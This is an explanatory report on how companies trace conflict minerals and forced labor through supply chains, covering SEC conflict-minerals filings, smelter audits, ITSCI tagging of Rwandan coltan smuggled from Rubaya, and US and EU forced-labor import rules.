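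A high response rate can also be misleading, because it covers only tier 1. Suppose every direct supplier replies to the brand, but each has heard from only 80 percent of its own suppliers, and each of those that replied has heard from 80 percent of theirs. The brand can report a 100 percent response rate even though its information covers only 64 percent of tier 3.

### A pump maker with 274 smelters

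Suppose the component maker has 50 customers and buys tantalum powder from four smelters, A, B, C and D. The phone brand's capacitors contain powder from A and B only. The component maker fills in the form once for the whole company and sends the same four names to all 50 customers. Smelter D, which no auditor has approved, buys ore in the eastern DRC.

If the list is complete, the brand knows that its tantalum came from at least one of the four smelters on it. That leaves 15 possible combinations, eight of which include D. Another customer, whose capacitors contain only D's powder, receives the same list. Every name on it is correct, but neither customer can tell which of the smelters its own tantalum came from.

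The brand now has reason to believe that its tantalum may be Congolese, so it must carry out due diligence. It asks the component maker about the particular capacitors it bought. The component maker can answer "A and B" only if it keeps the powders apart and records which batch went into which capacitor. Otherwise, the brand reports that it could not determine the tantalum's origin.

Gorman-Rupp, an Ohio pump maker, received the names of 274 smelters and refiners from its suppliers, among them the Perth Mint and the central bank of the Philippines. In its *Specialized Disclosure Report*, filed in June 2026, the company warns that some of these may not be in its supply chain and that others may be missing from the list. The list remained uncertain even though Gorman-Rupp had hired consultants, contacted direct suppliers repeatedly, and asked those that named high-risk smelters whether the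 names reflected actual purchases. It had also followed up with suppliers that had heard from fewer than half of their own suppliers, and asked smelters without a successful audit where their ore came from.

A company-wide list is still useful if it is complete and every smelter on it is acceptable, because the brand then doesn't need to know which ones supplied its metal. If the brand can persuade the component maker to drop smelter D for all 50 customers, it solves its problem without tracing any capacitors. Of the 274 smelters on Gorman-Rupp's list, 204 had passed an audit by the main industry program. The other 70 leave the company in the same position as the phone brand with smelter D. Company representatives told GAO that only the largest companies have enough bargaining power to get a smelter dropped.

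### What companies reported

GAO analyzed a random sample of 100 of the 1,017 filings made in 2023 and estimates that 94 percent of companies carried out due diligence. None of those companies could rule out the DRC or its neighbors as a source of their minerals. Of the same group, 62 percent could not determine whether the minerals came from the region, 33 percent concluded that they may have, and 5 percent gave no clear answer.

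Companies had sounded more confident after their first inquiry, when only 33 percent could not tell whether their minerals might have come from the region. Another 47 percent thought the minerals might have, and 16 percent had ruled it out or traced the metal to scrap. The results probably differ because the two stages set different standards. One Congolese source on a supplier's list is reason enough to believe that a product may contain Congolese tantalum, but confirming that it does takes much more evidence.

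Only 15 percent of the companies that did due diligence could say whether their minerals had benefited armed groups, and all of those said no. Their answers are weak evidence about the mines, because a company that discovered a payment to a militia would have good reason to change suppliers before it filed, or to call its findings inconclusive. None of the 100 companies, including those that said no armed group had benefited, labeled its products "DRC conflict free", the one claim that still requires an outside audit.

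The government has also not established how accurate those audits are. The law required the Department of Commerce to report on this by January 2013, but officials admitted that they lacked the expertise, according to GAO's *SEC Conflict Minerals Rule* (2016). According to later updates on the report's web page, the department reviewed the 19 audits filed in 2016, then stopped further work until the SEC revised its rule. The SEC has not done so, and in February 2026 the department again reported no progress.

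The results for earlier years look like this:

| GAO's estimates | 2015 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached a preliminary answer on origin | 49% | 51% | 63% |
| Carried out due diligence | 79% | Under 94% | 94% |
| Of those, could not determine origin | 67% | 53% | 62% |
| Of those, could say whether armed groups benefited | About 3% | Under 15% | 15% |

The changes from year to year may not reflect real trends. The estimates for 2022 and 2023 have a margin of error of up to 10 percentage points either way. Because the errors combine, the difference between two such estimates can be off by about 14 points. The rise from 53 to 62 percent in the share of companies that could not determine origin is well within that range, so it does not show that tracing got worse in 2023. The earlier fall from 67 to 53 percent is at the edge of the range and does not prove that tracing had improved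 either.

GAO did find one statistically significant change, the rise in preliminary answers from 49 percent in 2015 to 63 percent in 2023. But the figure varies from year to year. It was 66 percent in 2021 and 51 percent in 2022, and GAO's previous annual report found no significant change since 2015. The rise in companies able to say something about armed groups may also be real, since sampling error is smaller for percentages close to zero. Still, about 85 percent of the companies that did due diligence in 2023 could not say whether they had helped pay for the violence that led Congress to pass the law.

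Kim and Davis (2016), in *Challenges for Global Supply Chain Sustainability*, studied the first reports, which more than 1,300 companies filed in 2014. Almost 80 percent of the companies said they could not determine the country of origin, and only about 1 percent could vouch for their products with confidence. Companies that operated in more countries, or had larger and more dispersed supply chains, were less likely to declare their products conflict-free. This fits how the survey works, since each additional supplier adds names to the list and may fail to reply. It also means that the companies with the most bargaining power tend to have the supply chains that are hardest to trace.

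### The cost, and the attempt to end the rule

Companies have spent an estimated $709 million and six million staff hours on compliance, according to a June 2 letter to the President from the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026). The figures come from an August 2015 *Wall Street Journal* article, so they cover at most the first two rounds of reports. About 1,300 companies filed in each round, so the average was roughly $545,000 and 4,600 hours per company if the figures cover one round, and half that per round if they cover both. A company filing today probably spends less, because it has an established form, a supplier database and last year's report to start from.

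French Hill and Bill Huizenga, the two Republicans who signed the letter, ask the President to consider whether the recent peace agreements between the DRC and Rwanda justify ending the rule, and if not, to revise or waive it. They argue that the rule has pushed American companies out of Central Africa and left the region's minerals to China, and they cite GAO's finding that violence in the DRC has not fallen.

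To end the reporting duty, the President must certify that no armed groups are still directly involved in the minerals trade and benefiting from it. That would be hard to justify, since GAO cites a June 2024 finding by UN experts that armed groups controlled the trade in one territory of North Kivu. A waiver is easier to obtain. According to Ropes & Gray, the President only has to determine that it is in the interest of national security, and the SEC must then suspend the requirements for up to two years. A draft order suspending the rule circulated early in President Trump's first term, but he never signed it.

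Congress could also repeal the rule. Huizenga introduced a repeal bill in the U.S. House in January 2026, and the committee approved it a week later by 30 votes to 24, according to the bill tracker wtfvote.us. It had not reached a floor vote by mid-June, and it lapses unless it becomes law before this Congress ends in January 2027. NAM, the manufacturers' association that brought the 2014 case, has asked the administration to end the rule or support repeal. Neither the President nor Congress appears to have decided by early December 2026.

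According to GAO, the share of companies reporting that their minerals may have come from the DRC or its neighbors rose from 29 percent in 2015 to 47 percent in 2023, which accounts for the significant rise in preliminary answers. This increase does not fit well with the claim that the rule drove companies away from the region, since one would expect the share to fall if they had been leaving. But the answers often cover everything a supplier buys, so the increase may partly reflect longer lists of smelters and does not prove that companies bought more Congolese ore.

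### The case that reporting improved sourcing

Defenders of the rule point mostly to changes in how companies buy. Before 2010, few buyers had reason to ask which smelter made their tantalum. People in the industry told GAO that the rule made companies learn about their supply chains and gave them a reason to demand compliance from suppliers. Some companies wrote into their policies that they may stop buying from suppliers that pose a risk of supporting armed groups. One company reported removing from its supply chain every smelter that did not meet the main audit program's standards.

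Some of this testimony comes from people who work on responsible sourcing and may be inclined to think well of it. GAO found some of the 13 industry stakeholders it interviewed through an annual industry conference, and it does not present them as a representative sample. Companies' voluntary actions are better evidence. Most companies have kept filing full reports since 2017 although they have little reason to fear a penalty, which one stakeholder attributed to market pressure and the fear of losing business. In 2023, 42 companies also reported on their due diligence for cobalt, which the rule does not cover.

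The survey can have an effect even when it does not show where a company's own metal came from. Buyers learn which smelters their suppliers use, and a buyer with enough influence can press suppliers to drop the ones it does not trust. But replacing a supplier is slow and expensive, especially from several tiers away, and the buyer has to know which smelters to drop. About 79 percent of the companies that filed in 2023 relied on a smelter audit program for that judgment, so the value of their reports depends heavily on whether the auditors were right.

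## Checking where the chain narrows: smelter audits and tagged minerals

Smelters are the natural place to check tantalum supply chains, because they are few and offer the last chance to check the ore's origin before ore from different sources is mixed. According to *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026), an investigation by the London campaign group Global Witness, eight smelters processed most of the coltan, or tantalum ore, that Rwanda exported between January 2023 and September 2025. Six are in China, one is in Kazakhstan and one is in Thailand. The chain is also narrow before and after the smelters. Seven Rwandan companies exported almost 85 percent of the coltan, and about five manufacturers dominate the market for tantalum capacitors.

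Auditing eight smelters looks far more promising than sending forms to 1,000 suppliers. Under the OECD framework, smelters should therefore collect detailed information about the mines and traders that supply their ore, press those suppliers to reduce risks, and undergo regular audits. But a smelter in China learns about a mine in Central Africa mainly through paperwork, and much of that paperwork starts with a numbered tag on a bag of ore.

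### Who audits and who tags

The Responsible Minerals Initiative (RMI), the industry body that developed the survey form, runs the main audit program. Its auditors look at how a smelter checks its suppliers. A smelter that buys from high-risk areas must work out whether each mine could have produced the ore sold under its name, and the auditors review that assessment along with the trading links between mine and smelter. The auditors go through hundreds or thousands of transactions, depending on the smelter, according to the *RMI Statement Regarding Global Witness Report on Coltan* (2026).

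Tagging schemes cover the journey from the mine to the port. The best known is the International Tin Supply Chain Initiative (ITSCI), which the commodity trader Traxys and two large smelters helped to create in 2009. ITSCI supplies tags with unique numbers, and in Rwanda state mining board officials fasten them to bags of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore. In its reply to Global Witness, ITSCI (2026) says it hands out tags every two weeks, in quantities based on what each mine can plausibly produce. It also records incidents, such as a mine reporting more ore than it seems able to dig, and publishes summaries of them.

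Better Mining, a rival scheme owned by SLR Consulting, expanded in Rwanda in 2025. It also issues tags and monitors mines, but it does not publish its members' names or the risks it finds. Rwandan law requires exporters to have their minerals traced, so an exporter that leaves one scheme needs another, and some exporters have started their own.

Industry has helped to design, finance and run the due diligence systems, according to a Global Witness press release on allAfrica (2026). All eight smelters belong to ITSCI and to the tantalum industry association that jointly oversaw it. A separate non-profit organization has run ITSCI since May 2026, but it is too early to tell whether this will make it more independent of the companies it monitors.

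### How coltan from Rubaya became Rwandan

The mines around Rubaya, in Congo's North Kivu province, supply about 15 percent of the world's tantalum. M23, an armed group backed by the Rwandan army, seized the main roads around them in late 2023 and the mines in April 2024. UN experts estimate that M23 has made $800,000 a month since then by taxing the production and trade of coltan.

ITSCI suspended tagging in the surrounding territory in December 2023 and May 2024, which made the ore ineligible for trade. This is what a tagging scheme should do when an armed group takes over a mine. But tags were still available across the border in Rwanda, which mines its own coltan. Traders took the Rubaya ore there, and according to the United Nations Group of Experts monitoring the conflict (2025), it was mixed with Rwandan ore and exported.

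At first, much of the ore crossed at lightly guarded stretches of the border. After M23 captured Goma in January 2025, trucks could use the main crossing. The experts counted nine trucks and three smaller vehicles carrying Rubaya minerals there in the last week of March 2025. They estimated that week's traffic at 195 tons, assuming 20 tons per truck and 5 per smaller vehicle.

Estimates of the smuggled total vary. Reuters' *Congo rebels muddy minerals market with illegal Rwanda exports, says UN report* (2025) gives the experts' figure for 2024 as at least 150 tonnes, already the largest contamination of the region's mineral supply on record. Global Witness, citing the same experts, writes that smugglers took more than 120 tonnes a month to Rwanda between May and October 2024, or over 700 tonnes in all. Swissinfo describes the 120 tonnes as the monthly production that M23 taxed, so some of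 it may have gone elsewhere. Neither total comes from weighing the ore, and the lower one is a minimum while the higher one is an estimate.

Exporters sent the coltan from Kigali, the Rwandan capital, to ports in Tanzania and Kenya. Most sold it to trading companies in places such as the United Arab Emirates, Hong Kong and Luxembourg, which sold it on to smelters. RMI's program assessed all eight smelters in 2024 or 2025, and all passed. Seven of these audits covered at least part of the period when M23 held the mines.

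### How strong the evidence is

The audit results and ITSCI's suspensions are documented, and M23's control of the mines and the smuggling to Rwanda are well established. The UN experts acknowledge in their midterm report (United Nations, 2025) that few documents definitively prove illicit trade in the DRC, and M23 has kept the experts out of Goma since January 2025. They rely on eyewitnesses, including people inside M23, and check their accounts against other independent sources, photographs and satellite images. Amnesty International also reported that M23 trafficked coltan and gold to Rwanda, in a release carried by allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026).

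The evidence about the tags is less certain because it comes from interviews with smugglers. Four traders told Global Witness that ITSCI tags were attached to the Rubaya coltan they sold to ITSCI members. One said the exporter attaches the tags in Kigali "and thus it becomes Rwandan coltan". Another said he could call the mining authorities and they would bring as many tags as he needed, and a third said he received tags in a town on the Congolese side of the border. In at least two cases the buyers attached the tags themselves, although only officials may do so.

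ITSCI denies that officials receive unlimited tags, and says it has heard this claim about tags from other schemes. Both accounts could be partly true. If a mine produces less than ITSCI expects, it has tags left over, and an official or mine owner can sell them without ITSCI issuing too many. ITSCI accepts that people can misuse tags, and in 2025 it recorded 184 incidents involving implausible production or similar problems, 44 of them high-risk.

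Global Witness names five of the seven largest exporters as buyers of Rubaya coltan, but the evidence differs a good deal between them.

| Exporter | Evidence of buying Rubaya coltan | ITSCI's response by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kanzamin | Four traders and an employee | High-risk incident, no suspension |
| African Panther Resources | Five traders | Suspended, then reinstated after three months |
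| Boss Mining Solution | One trader and the UN experts | Incident reports, no suspension |
| Philbert Trading Minerals | Two smugglers | Suspended |
| Sunrise Metal Company | Offer to an undercover researcher | Suspended |

The case against Sunrise is the weakest. A Global Witness researcher posed as a trader from Rubaya, and the company offered to buy the coltan and help get it across the border. The offer shows that Sunrise was willing to buy smuggled ore, and perhaps that it had done so before, but nobody described an actual sale. Elsewhere in its report, Global Witness says only that it suspects Sunrise. African Panther has denied buying conflict coltan in the past, and the other four did not reply.

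The evidence linking exporters to smelters is mostly trade data. African Panther sold almost exclusively to Traxys until March 2025, and Traxys shipped coltan, possibly from Rwanda, to the Chinese smelter Jiujiang Tanbre in August and September 2024. Global Witness concludes that Jiujiang Tanbre received conflict coltan. This is a reasonable inference, but Traxys also buys from other suppliers, and it replied that its coltan came from specific Rwandan mines and differed in mineralogy from Congolese ore. The link to another Chinese smelter, Ningxia Orient, depends entirely on Sunrise. Ulba, the smelter in Kazakhstan, confirmed that it had bought from the trader East Rise Corporation but denied that the coltan was connected to conflict. The US Treasury sanctioned East Rise in 2025 for dealing in conflict minerals.

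RMI objects that shipping records cannot reliably show where ore came from or when it was mined, and cites a shipment that spent more than a year in a warehouse before it reached the smelter. ITSCI similarly objects that Global Witness identifies no specific shipment linked to conflict financing. These objections weaken the claims about individual smelters much more than the claim that Rubaya ore entered the trade as Rwandan, a conclusion the UN experts reached by other means. They also weaken the case for relying on audits, because if neither customs records nor RMI's own files can show which shipment came from Rubaya, a successful audit can't show that none did.

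Brands such as Amazon, Microsoft, Sony and Toyota are even further removed. They appear in the investigation because their reports list one or more of the suspect smelters. Like the pump maker's list of 274 smelters, these lists do not show which smelter's metal is in which product.

### What the export figures suggest

Mixing smuggled ore with local ore raises a country's recorded exports, and anyone who does it has to explain the sudden increase. Rwanda's official coltan exports rose from 1,046 tonnes in 2021 to 2,743 tonnes in 2025. The figures below come from Global Witness and ITSCI.

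| Coltan from Rwanda, tonnes | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official exports | 2,070 | 2,384 | 2,743 |
| Exports with ITSCI tags | 2,021 | 2,354 | 2,038 |
| Imports reported by other countries | – | About 2,900 | 3,264 |

In 2024, the year M23 took Rubaya, Rwanda's official coltan exports grew by 314 tonnes and its tagged exports by 333. Nearly all of Rwanda's coltan carried ITSCI tags that year, so if a significant amount of Rubaya ore left Rwanda through official channels, it carried ITSCI tags. Other countries also reported importing about 500 tonnes more than Rwanda reported exporting, so some coltan may have left Rwanda unrecorded, though trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons.

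ITSCI questions the estimate of 120 tonnes a month because tagged exports rose by only about 300 tonnes in 2024. At 120 tonnes a month, 960 tonnes would have come in from May to December. Global Witness answers that smuggling was already high before M23 arrived, so the new ore may partly have replaced older smuggled ore. That is possible, but it makes the estimate harder to test, since almost any rise in exports would then fit it.

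Some of the growth may be genuine, as ITSCI argues that investors have developed new mines in Rwanda. To account for the country's exports, the Rwanda Development Board declared that Rwanda produces 8,000 to 9,000 tons of tin, tantalum and tungsten ore a year. The UN experts found that the national statistics institute, independent geological studies and ITSCI's own records contradicted this. The Rwandan government replied that Rwanda has a regulated mining sector and has invested in processing, according to *Mineral smuggling from Congo to Rwanda at ‘unprecedented levels’, UN says*.

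### Why the audits found nothing

A smelter's auditors have to judge whether a mine could have produced the ore sold under its name. Suppose a mine can dig 10 tonnes a month, and in one month someone sells 8 tonnes under its name to each of three smelters. Each auditor sees 8 tonnes from a mine that can produce 10 and finds nothing wrong. Only someone who adds up the sales to all three smelters will notice that the mine has apparently sold 24 tonnes.

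Global Witness points out that smelters and auditors usually do not know who else buys from the same mine, or how much. RMI is discussing how it might use broader trade data to supplement its audits. ITSCI can add up a mine's sales more easily because it knows how many tags each mine has used, and it says it compares the totals with what the mine can produce. But it refused to give Global Witness its figures for individual mines and suppliers, citing confidentiality. Smelters' reluctance to name their sources makes the supplier survey uninformative, and ITSCI's refusal creates a similar problem one stage closer to the mine.

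A second tracing scheme makes it even harder to check a mine's sales against its output. In 2025 several mining companies began to use more than one scheme. A mine with two sets of tags can sell twice what it produces while the amount recorded by each scheme looks plausible. Because of this risk, ITSCI stopped supplying tags to these companies until they agreed on controls.

Two of the audits had a simpler weakness. According to the audit reports, neither of the smelters, Jiujiang Jinxin and Ximei Resources, bought from high-risk areas, but trade data show that both received Rwandan coltan in the period covered. RMI attributes this to the delay between mining and delivery. If that is right, one year's audit may miss ore that doesn't reach the smelter until the next, and any correction comes long after the metal has gone into capacitors.

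### The tests that could have checked the ore

Coltan still carries some evidence of its origin before it reaches the smelter. German researchers developed an "analytical fingerprint" for tin, tantalum and tungsten ores based on their geochemical composition, much like the passport for gold. The test analyzes the ore, so a false Rwandan tag on a bag from Rubaya would not affect the result. Mixing Rubaya ore with Rwandan ore would probably make the result harder to interpret, which is a reason to sample the ore as early as possible.

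The fingerprint cost millions of dollars to develop, but according to Global Witness nobody has ever used it for its intended purpose. An expert involved in the matter said Rwanda had repeatedly refused to use it. Rwanda questioned its reliability, although specialists broadly regard it as accurate. Rwanda also opposed a regional commission of inquiry into mineral smuggling, which neighboring governments set up anyway in August 2025, according to the United Nations experts.

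Private companies use similar methods. Halcyon, a trading company in the United Arab Emirates, and SOGECOM, a Congolese exporter that sold to it, both cited geochemical fingerprinting when they denied buying Rubaya coltan in 2023. Their results may be correct, but a test that the seller commissions and nobody else can inspect has much the same weakness as a tag. Forced-labor investigators have similar physical tests for cotton and other goods, and the reliability of those tests also depends heavily on who takes the sample.

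The grade of the ore, meaning the share of tantalum in it, is a cheaper warning sign. Laboratories usually measure it before export because it determines the price. Global Witness saw a test result from Alex Stewart International showing a grade of more than 41 percent, while Rwandan coltan typically has a much lower grade. One sample proves little, and the company declined to comment. But since most shipments are already tested, comparing the result with the usual grade at the mine named on the tag would cost almost nothing. ITSCI found a similar discrepancy at five of Kanzamin's suppliers, whose mixed lots of tin ore and coltan contained more coltan than expected.

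Geologists could also visit the mines and estimate how much they can produce. The UN experts found that some Rwandan exporters had defended their figures without the independent geological check that industry standards require. The experts recommend extending such checks to small-scale mines, which make up most of Rwanda's mines for these minerals. That would mean visiting many remote sites, which checking at smelters was supposed to avoid.

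### Many checks of the same tag

A tag on a bag of ore shows that someone issued it, but doesn't prove where the ore came from. The official who attaches the tag in Rwanda is supposed to know the origin, and nobody after him does. If he is mistaken or takes a bribe, a false origin enters the records under a genuine tag number, and every later document can repeat that origin even if it reports the tag correctly.

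The companies' replies to Global Witness show how much they rely on this one act. Minterra, a trader, defended its Rwandan supplier partly by citing the supplier's ITSCI membership, and Novacore, another trader, said its shipments complied with ITSCI's requirements. Samsung said it had no concerns about Ningxia Orient because the smelter had passed its RMI audit. Ericsson also replied that the smelters in question had passed, but promised to review the cases. Toyota and Sony referred to their supplier policies. Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Vodafone and LG Display did not answer Global Witness, although the Business and Human Rights Centre later obtained a response from Amazon (*DRC/Rwanda*).

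The operators of the two systems these companies rely on do not claim to guarantee the ore. ITSCI stresses that it does not certify minerals and that companies remain responsible for their own due diligence. RMI's audit standard includes a disclaimer that the audit does not determine whether a smelter's material is conflict-free. Both statements fairly describe what the systems can do, and the section 1502 rule does not require more. But the EU recognized RMI's program under its conflict-minerals regulation in 2025, so importers can rely on it to claim that they have met their duties. Brands therefore treat the systems as an assurance, although the providers describe them as an aid to the brands' own inquiries.

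Adding more checks of this kind helps less than one might expect. Suppose an exporter, a smelter and an auditor each have an 80 percent chance of catching a smuggled lot. If they examine the ore independently, only 0.8 percent of smuggled lots get past all three. If all three look only at the tag, and a false tag has a 20 percent chance of looking right, then 20 percent get through, the same as with a single check.

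Tags do protect against later tampering. In early 2025 M23 looted more than 500 tons of minerals, some of them already tagged, from exporters' warehouses. ITSCI immediately cancelled the tags and logbooks, so nobody could use the numbers to sell the stolen ore. But M23's fighters had removed the tags, and the ore went to Rwanda, where it was mixed with local production. Cancelling a tag doesn't stop someone who can get a new one for the same ore. Signed records of what an AI agent did have the same limit, since a valid signature shows who made a statement but not whether it is true.

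Better Mining denies that it tagged conflict coltan and says that Global Witness has produced no evidence that such coltan entered its system. It cites its checks on new members, monitoring at mines, controls on tags and outside audits. Global Witness relies on traders who said they had sold Rubaya coltan to two exporters, Space Mining and Philbert, when the exporters were probably or certainly working with Better Mining. Space Mining, at least, belonged to both schemes at the time, so the traders' accounts do not show whose tags, if any, went onto the bags.

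### Suspended exporters and their new customers

By July 2026, ITSCI had imposed its strongest sanction, suspension, on six Rwandan exporters for failing to show enough evidence of due diligence, and had opened high-risk incidents against others. A buyer could hardly have done this through flow-down clauses.

Several of the exporters stayed in business. ITSCI suspended Philbert in November 2025, and Philbert began working with Better Mining the same month. Sunrise stopped exporting after its suspension in April 2025, but Better Off Equipment & Solutions, a company with the same address in its corporate documents, immediately began selling coltan to three of Sunrise's former customers. Better Off also works with Better Mining. Buyers can adapt as quickly. Traxys received its last shipment from African Panther five days after the suspension and was buying from a new exporter within three weeks.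 Traxys says it had signed the new contracts beforehand and stopped buying Rwandan tantalum altogether in May 2025.

In 2025, exports with ITSCI tags fell by 316 tonnes while Rwanda's total exports continued to rise. About half of official exports of tin, tantalum and tungsten were outside ITSCI. ITSCI cites this as evidence that it is no longer the dominant scheme and should not take all the blame, which is fair. It also means that a strict scheme loses business to a lenient one. Checks at a choke point are of little use if exporters can choose who carries them out, even though competition may have looked like the remedy when Global Witness criticized ITSCI's near-monopoly in 2022.

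Smelters are harder to replace, and pressure on them has had some effect. Taniobis, the smelter in Thailand, stopped buying from the DRC and Rwanda at the end of 2023, and Ulba stopped buying from the region in May 2024. Apple told its suppliers that their smelters must suspend purchases from both countries because it doubted that the industry schemes could still do the necessary checks. Apple did not explain how it can be sure they comply, given that smelters mix ore from many places and the two countries produced about 60 percent of the world's tantalum in 2024, by the US Geological Survey's estimate. ITSCI objects that leaving a whole country also punishes honest miners, which the OECD framework was meant to prevent. Global Witness itself would allow purchases from Rwanda if the buyer checks the ore's origin and grade before export.

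A stronger argument for keeping the schemes is that much of the evidence against the exporters comes from ITSCI's published incidents. The smelter lists that brands compile for their reports also let investigators follow the coltan further. Before the first suspension, ITSCI staff had noted that three of Space Mining's four suppliers appeared to be selling far more than they mined. ITSCI had this information at the choke point but failed to act on it when it admitted the company in 2024. It suspended the company in October 2025.

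ITSCI covers only tin, tantalum and tungsten, so gold lacks such records and smugglers don't need to find tags for it. GAO also describes gold as more portable than these minerals. A smuggler can carry a valuable amount of gold in a pocket. Moving 195 tons of ore took a convoy of trucks across a main border post, and a rise of several hundred tonnes in coltan exports shows up in several countries' trade statistics.

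## Stopping goods at the border: forced-labor import rules

Unlike an exporter that ITSCI suspends, which can look for another tracing scheme, an importer has no other customs agency to turn to. CBP can refuse a shipment of phones or shirts without having a contract with anyone in the supply chain. The importer then loses the sale, so it has a strong reason to answer questions that it could leave open in a conflict-minerals survey.

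### From single orders to a presumption

Section 307 of the Tariff Act long worked case by case. If CBP reasonably suspects that goods from a particular source involve forced labor, it issues a withhold release order and holds those goods at the port. The importer generally has three months to show they are admissible, according to Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … the New CBP Supply Chain* (2026). If the evidence amounts to probable cause and the Secretary of Homeland Security agrees, CBP issues a finding and can seize the goods.

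CBP issues few such orders. *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) counts two in 2024, five in 2025 and four in the first half of 2026. CBP can relax an order when conditions improve, as it did with one on palm oil after concluding that the producer had dealt with the problem.

Investigating one factory at a time makes little sense where the state organizes the forced labor. In January 2021 CBP therefore issued orders covering cotton and tomatoes from all of Xinjiang, according to *Insufficient Diligence*, a May 2024 report by the Senate Finance Committee's Democratic staff. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act extended this approach to all goods from the region. It also covers everything made by companies on its Entity List, wherever their factories are. Some of these companies take workers from "labor transfer" programs, in which the authorities send Uyghurs to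 factories elsewhere in China. The list has had 190 names since October 29, 2026, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026).

Importers already had to prove a lot under the older orders. Mondaq's *CBP Issues Flurry of Forced Labor Guidance* describes a clothing importer that submitted certificates of origin, invoices, payment records and supply chain maps for its cotton, but CBP still refused the goods. Miller & Chevalier's *CBP's Latest Forced Labor Rulings Offer Insight into Documents Needed* explains that in rulings on cotton from the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, CBP asked for production records from every company at every step, beginning with the raw material. The act mainly shifted the burden of proof to the importer from the start, so CBP no longer needs evidence against a particular factory,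 which it could rarely visit.

### Getting a shirt released

If CBP suspects that a shirt sewn in Vietnam from Chinese fabric contains cotton grown in Xinjiang, it can detain the shirt, and the importer has 30 days to respond. The importer can argue that the act does not apply because the cotton came from somewhere else, such as Brazil. Or it can accept that the cotton came from Xinjiang and try to prove that nobody was forced to pick or process it. If CBP has already established the link to Xinjiang, it excludes the shirt straight away, and the importer has 180 days to protest.

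The second argument is very hard to win because the importer would need evidence about working conditions in a region where, according to the Senate Finance Committee, nobody can carry out a credible human rights audit. In practice, the presumption works much like a ban on goods from the region, and most disputes are about where the material came from.

For cotton, the importer may have to trace the fiber back to individual bales. It needs purchase orders, proof of payment, shipping documents and production records that are consistent with one another from the bale to the shirt. Foley & Lardner also advises importers to look for factories whose recorded output exceeds their capacity, a warning sign auditors also look for at Rwandan mines. According to McAllister and colleagues, CBP is unlikely to accept sworn statements, redacted records or untranslated documents, and missing records from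 one supplier can defeat an attempt to overturn the presumption.

Even a complete file may not prove where a shirt's cotton came from. Suppose a spinning mill buys 100 tonnes of cotton from Brazil and 100 tonnes from Xinjiang. It can give every customer genuine invoices for the Brazilian cotton, but these won't show which cotton went into which shirt. To show that, the mill would have to keep the two apart and record each batch, as with the component maker's tantalum powders.

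A laboratory can test a claim about where a shirt's cotton was grown by comparing its fibers with samples from known growing regions. The test measures isotopes, the heavier and lighter forms of elements such as hydrogen and oxygen. The proportions of these isotopes in water vary with climate and geography, and cotton plants take up the local water and build its hydrogen and oxygen into their fibers. The June 2026 customs guidance includes advice on isotope testing, which CBP may use to check claims about origin and assess the risk that a supplier has mixed materials.

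These tests give only a probability that cotton came from a particular region, because regions with similar climates can produce similar results and a blend of cottons may resemble none of its sources. Suppose a test is right 95 percent of the time, both for shirts with Xinjiang cotton and for shirts without it, and 5 percent of all shirts contain such cotton. Out of 10,000 shirts, the test would correctly flag 475 of the 500 that contain it and wrongly flag 475 of the 9,500 that don't, so half of the positive results would be wrong. A positive result is therefore a good reason to demand documents but weak grounds for convicting anyone. A test is also stronger evidence when CBP picks the sample, because an importer can choose a clean shirt to send to the laboratory.

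Tests have suggested that some Labubu dolls, a popular collectible, contained Xinjiang cotton, which would trigger the presumption, according to IANS's *US lawmakers escalate pressure on DHS over Xinjiang-linked forced‑labour imports* (2026). But laboratory tests can't detect whether a listed company used transferred workers to make an electronic part outside Xinjiang.

### The European ban

The EU's Forced Labour Regulation will apply from December 14, 2027. It bans products made with forced labor at any point in the supply chain (Covington, *European Commission Publishes Forced Labour Regulation Guidelines*, 2026), and the ban covers both sales within the EU and exports from it. Unlike the due diligence directive, it applies to companies of any size (Jones Day, *EU Forced Labor Guidelines*, 2026), so a small clothing importer has to comply along with the largest brands.

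The Commission issued guidelines on the regulation in June 2026. The final version appeared unchanged in the EU's Official Journal on September 3, according to Linklaters' *EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026). The guidelines, which are not binding, recommend a due diligence process much like the directive's, although the regulation itself does not require one.

Compliance with the regulation depends on the result. Steptoe's *Human Rights Due Diligence vs Documentary Compliance* (2026) points out that a company with an excellent program can still lose the right to sell a product if the program finds forced labor but fails to end it. A brand could therefore fully meet its duties under the directive and still have to withdraw its phones.

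The biggest difference from the US act is that EU authorities must prove that someone used forced labor, first in a preliminary inquiry and then in a full investigation. The Commission leads the case if the forced labor took place outside the EU, according to the International Cocoa Initiative (2026). CBP can keep the Vietnamese shirt out because the importer cannot rule out Xinjiang cotton, while the Commission would have to show that forced labor went into the shirt.

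This protects honest importers that keep poor records. It will also make cases against state-run forced labor difficult, since investigators can't expect free access to the workers. The regulation partly addresses this by letting authorities decide cases using other available facts when a company or government obstructs them. But if the Commission is reluctant to use that power and insists on direct evidence from inside Xinjiang, the ban will hardly affect goods from there.

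### What the customs figures show

CBP publishes its enforcement figures on an online dashboard. In January 2026 it began counting each import transaction as a separate shipment, according to CBP's *Revamped Forced Labor Website and 2026 Update* (2026), and it has stopped updating the old version of the dashboard. News reports and law firms still quote figures from both versions, which explains many of the contradictions between their figures.

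The table gives CBP's figures as compiled in Capstone's *Plenty of Downside for Investors from a Trade Tool Trump Hasn’t Used* (2026). US fiscal years begin in October, so fiscal 2022 covers only the law's first few months. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other two columns.

| Fiscal year | Shipments detained | Value | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,335 | $471 million | $202,000 |
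| 2023 | 10,855 | $1,420 million | $131,000 |
| 2024 | 11,307 | $1,762 million | $156,000 |
| 2025 | 11,382 | $167 million | $15,000 |
| 2026, to early in the year | 5,650 | $112 million | $20,000 |

From the start of fiscal 2025 to April 2026, CBP detained 17,651 shipments worth about $295 million, according to McAllister and colleagues. It denied entry to 10,959 of them, or 62 percent. The others had entered the country or were waiting for a decision.

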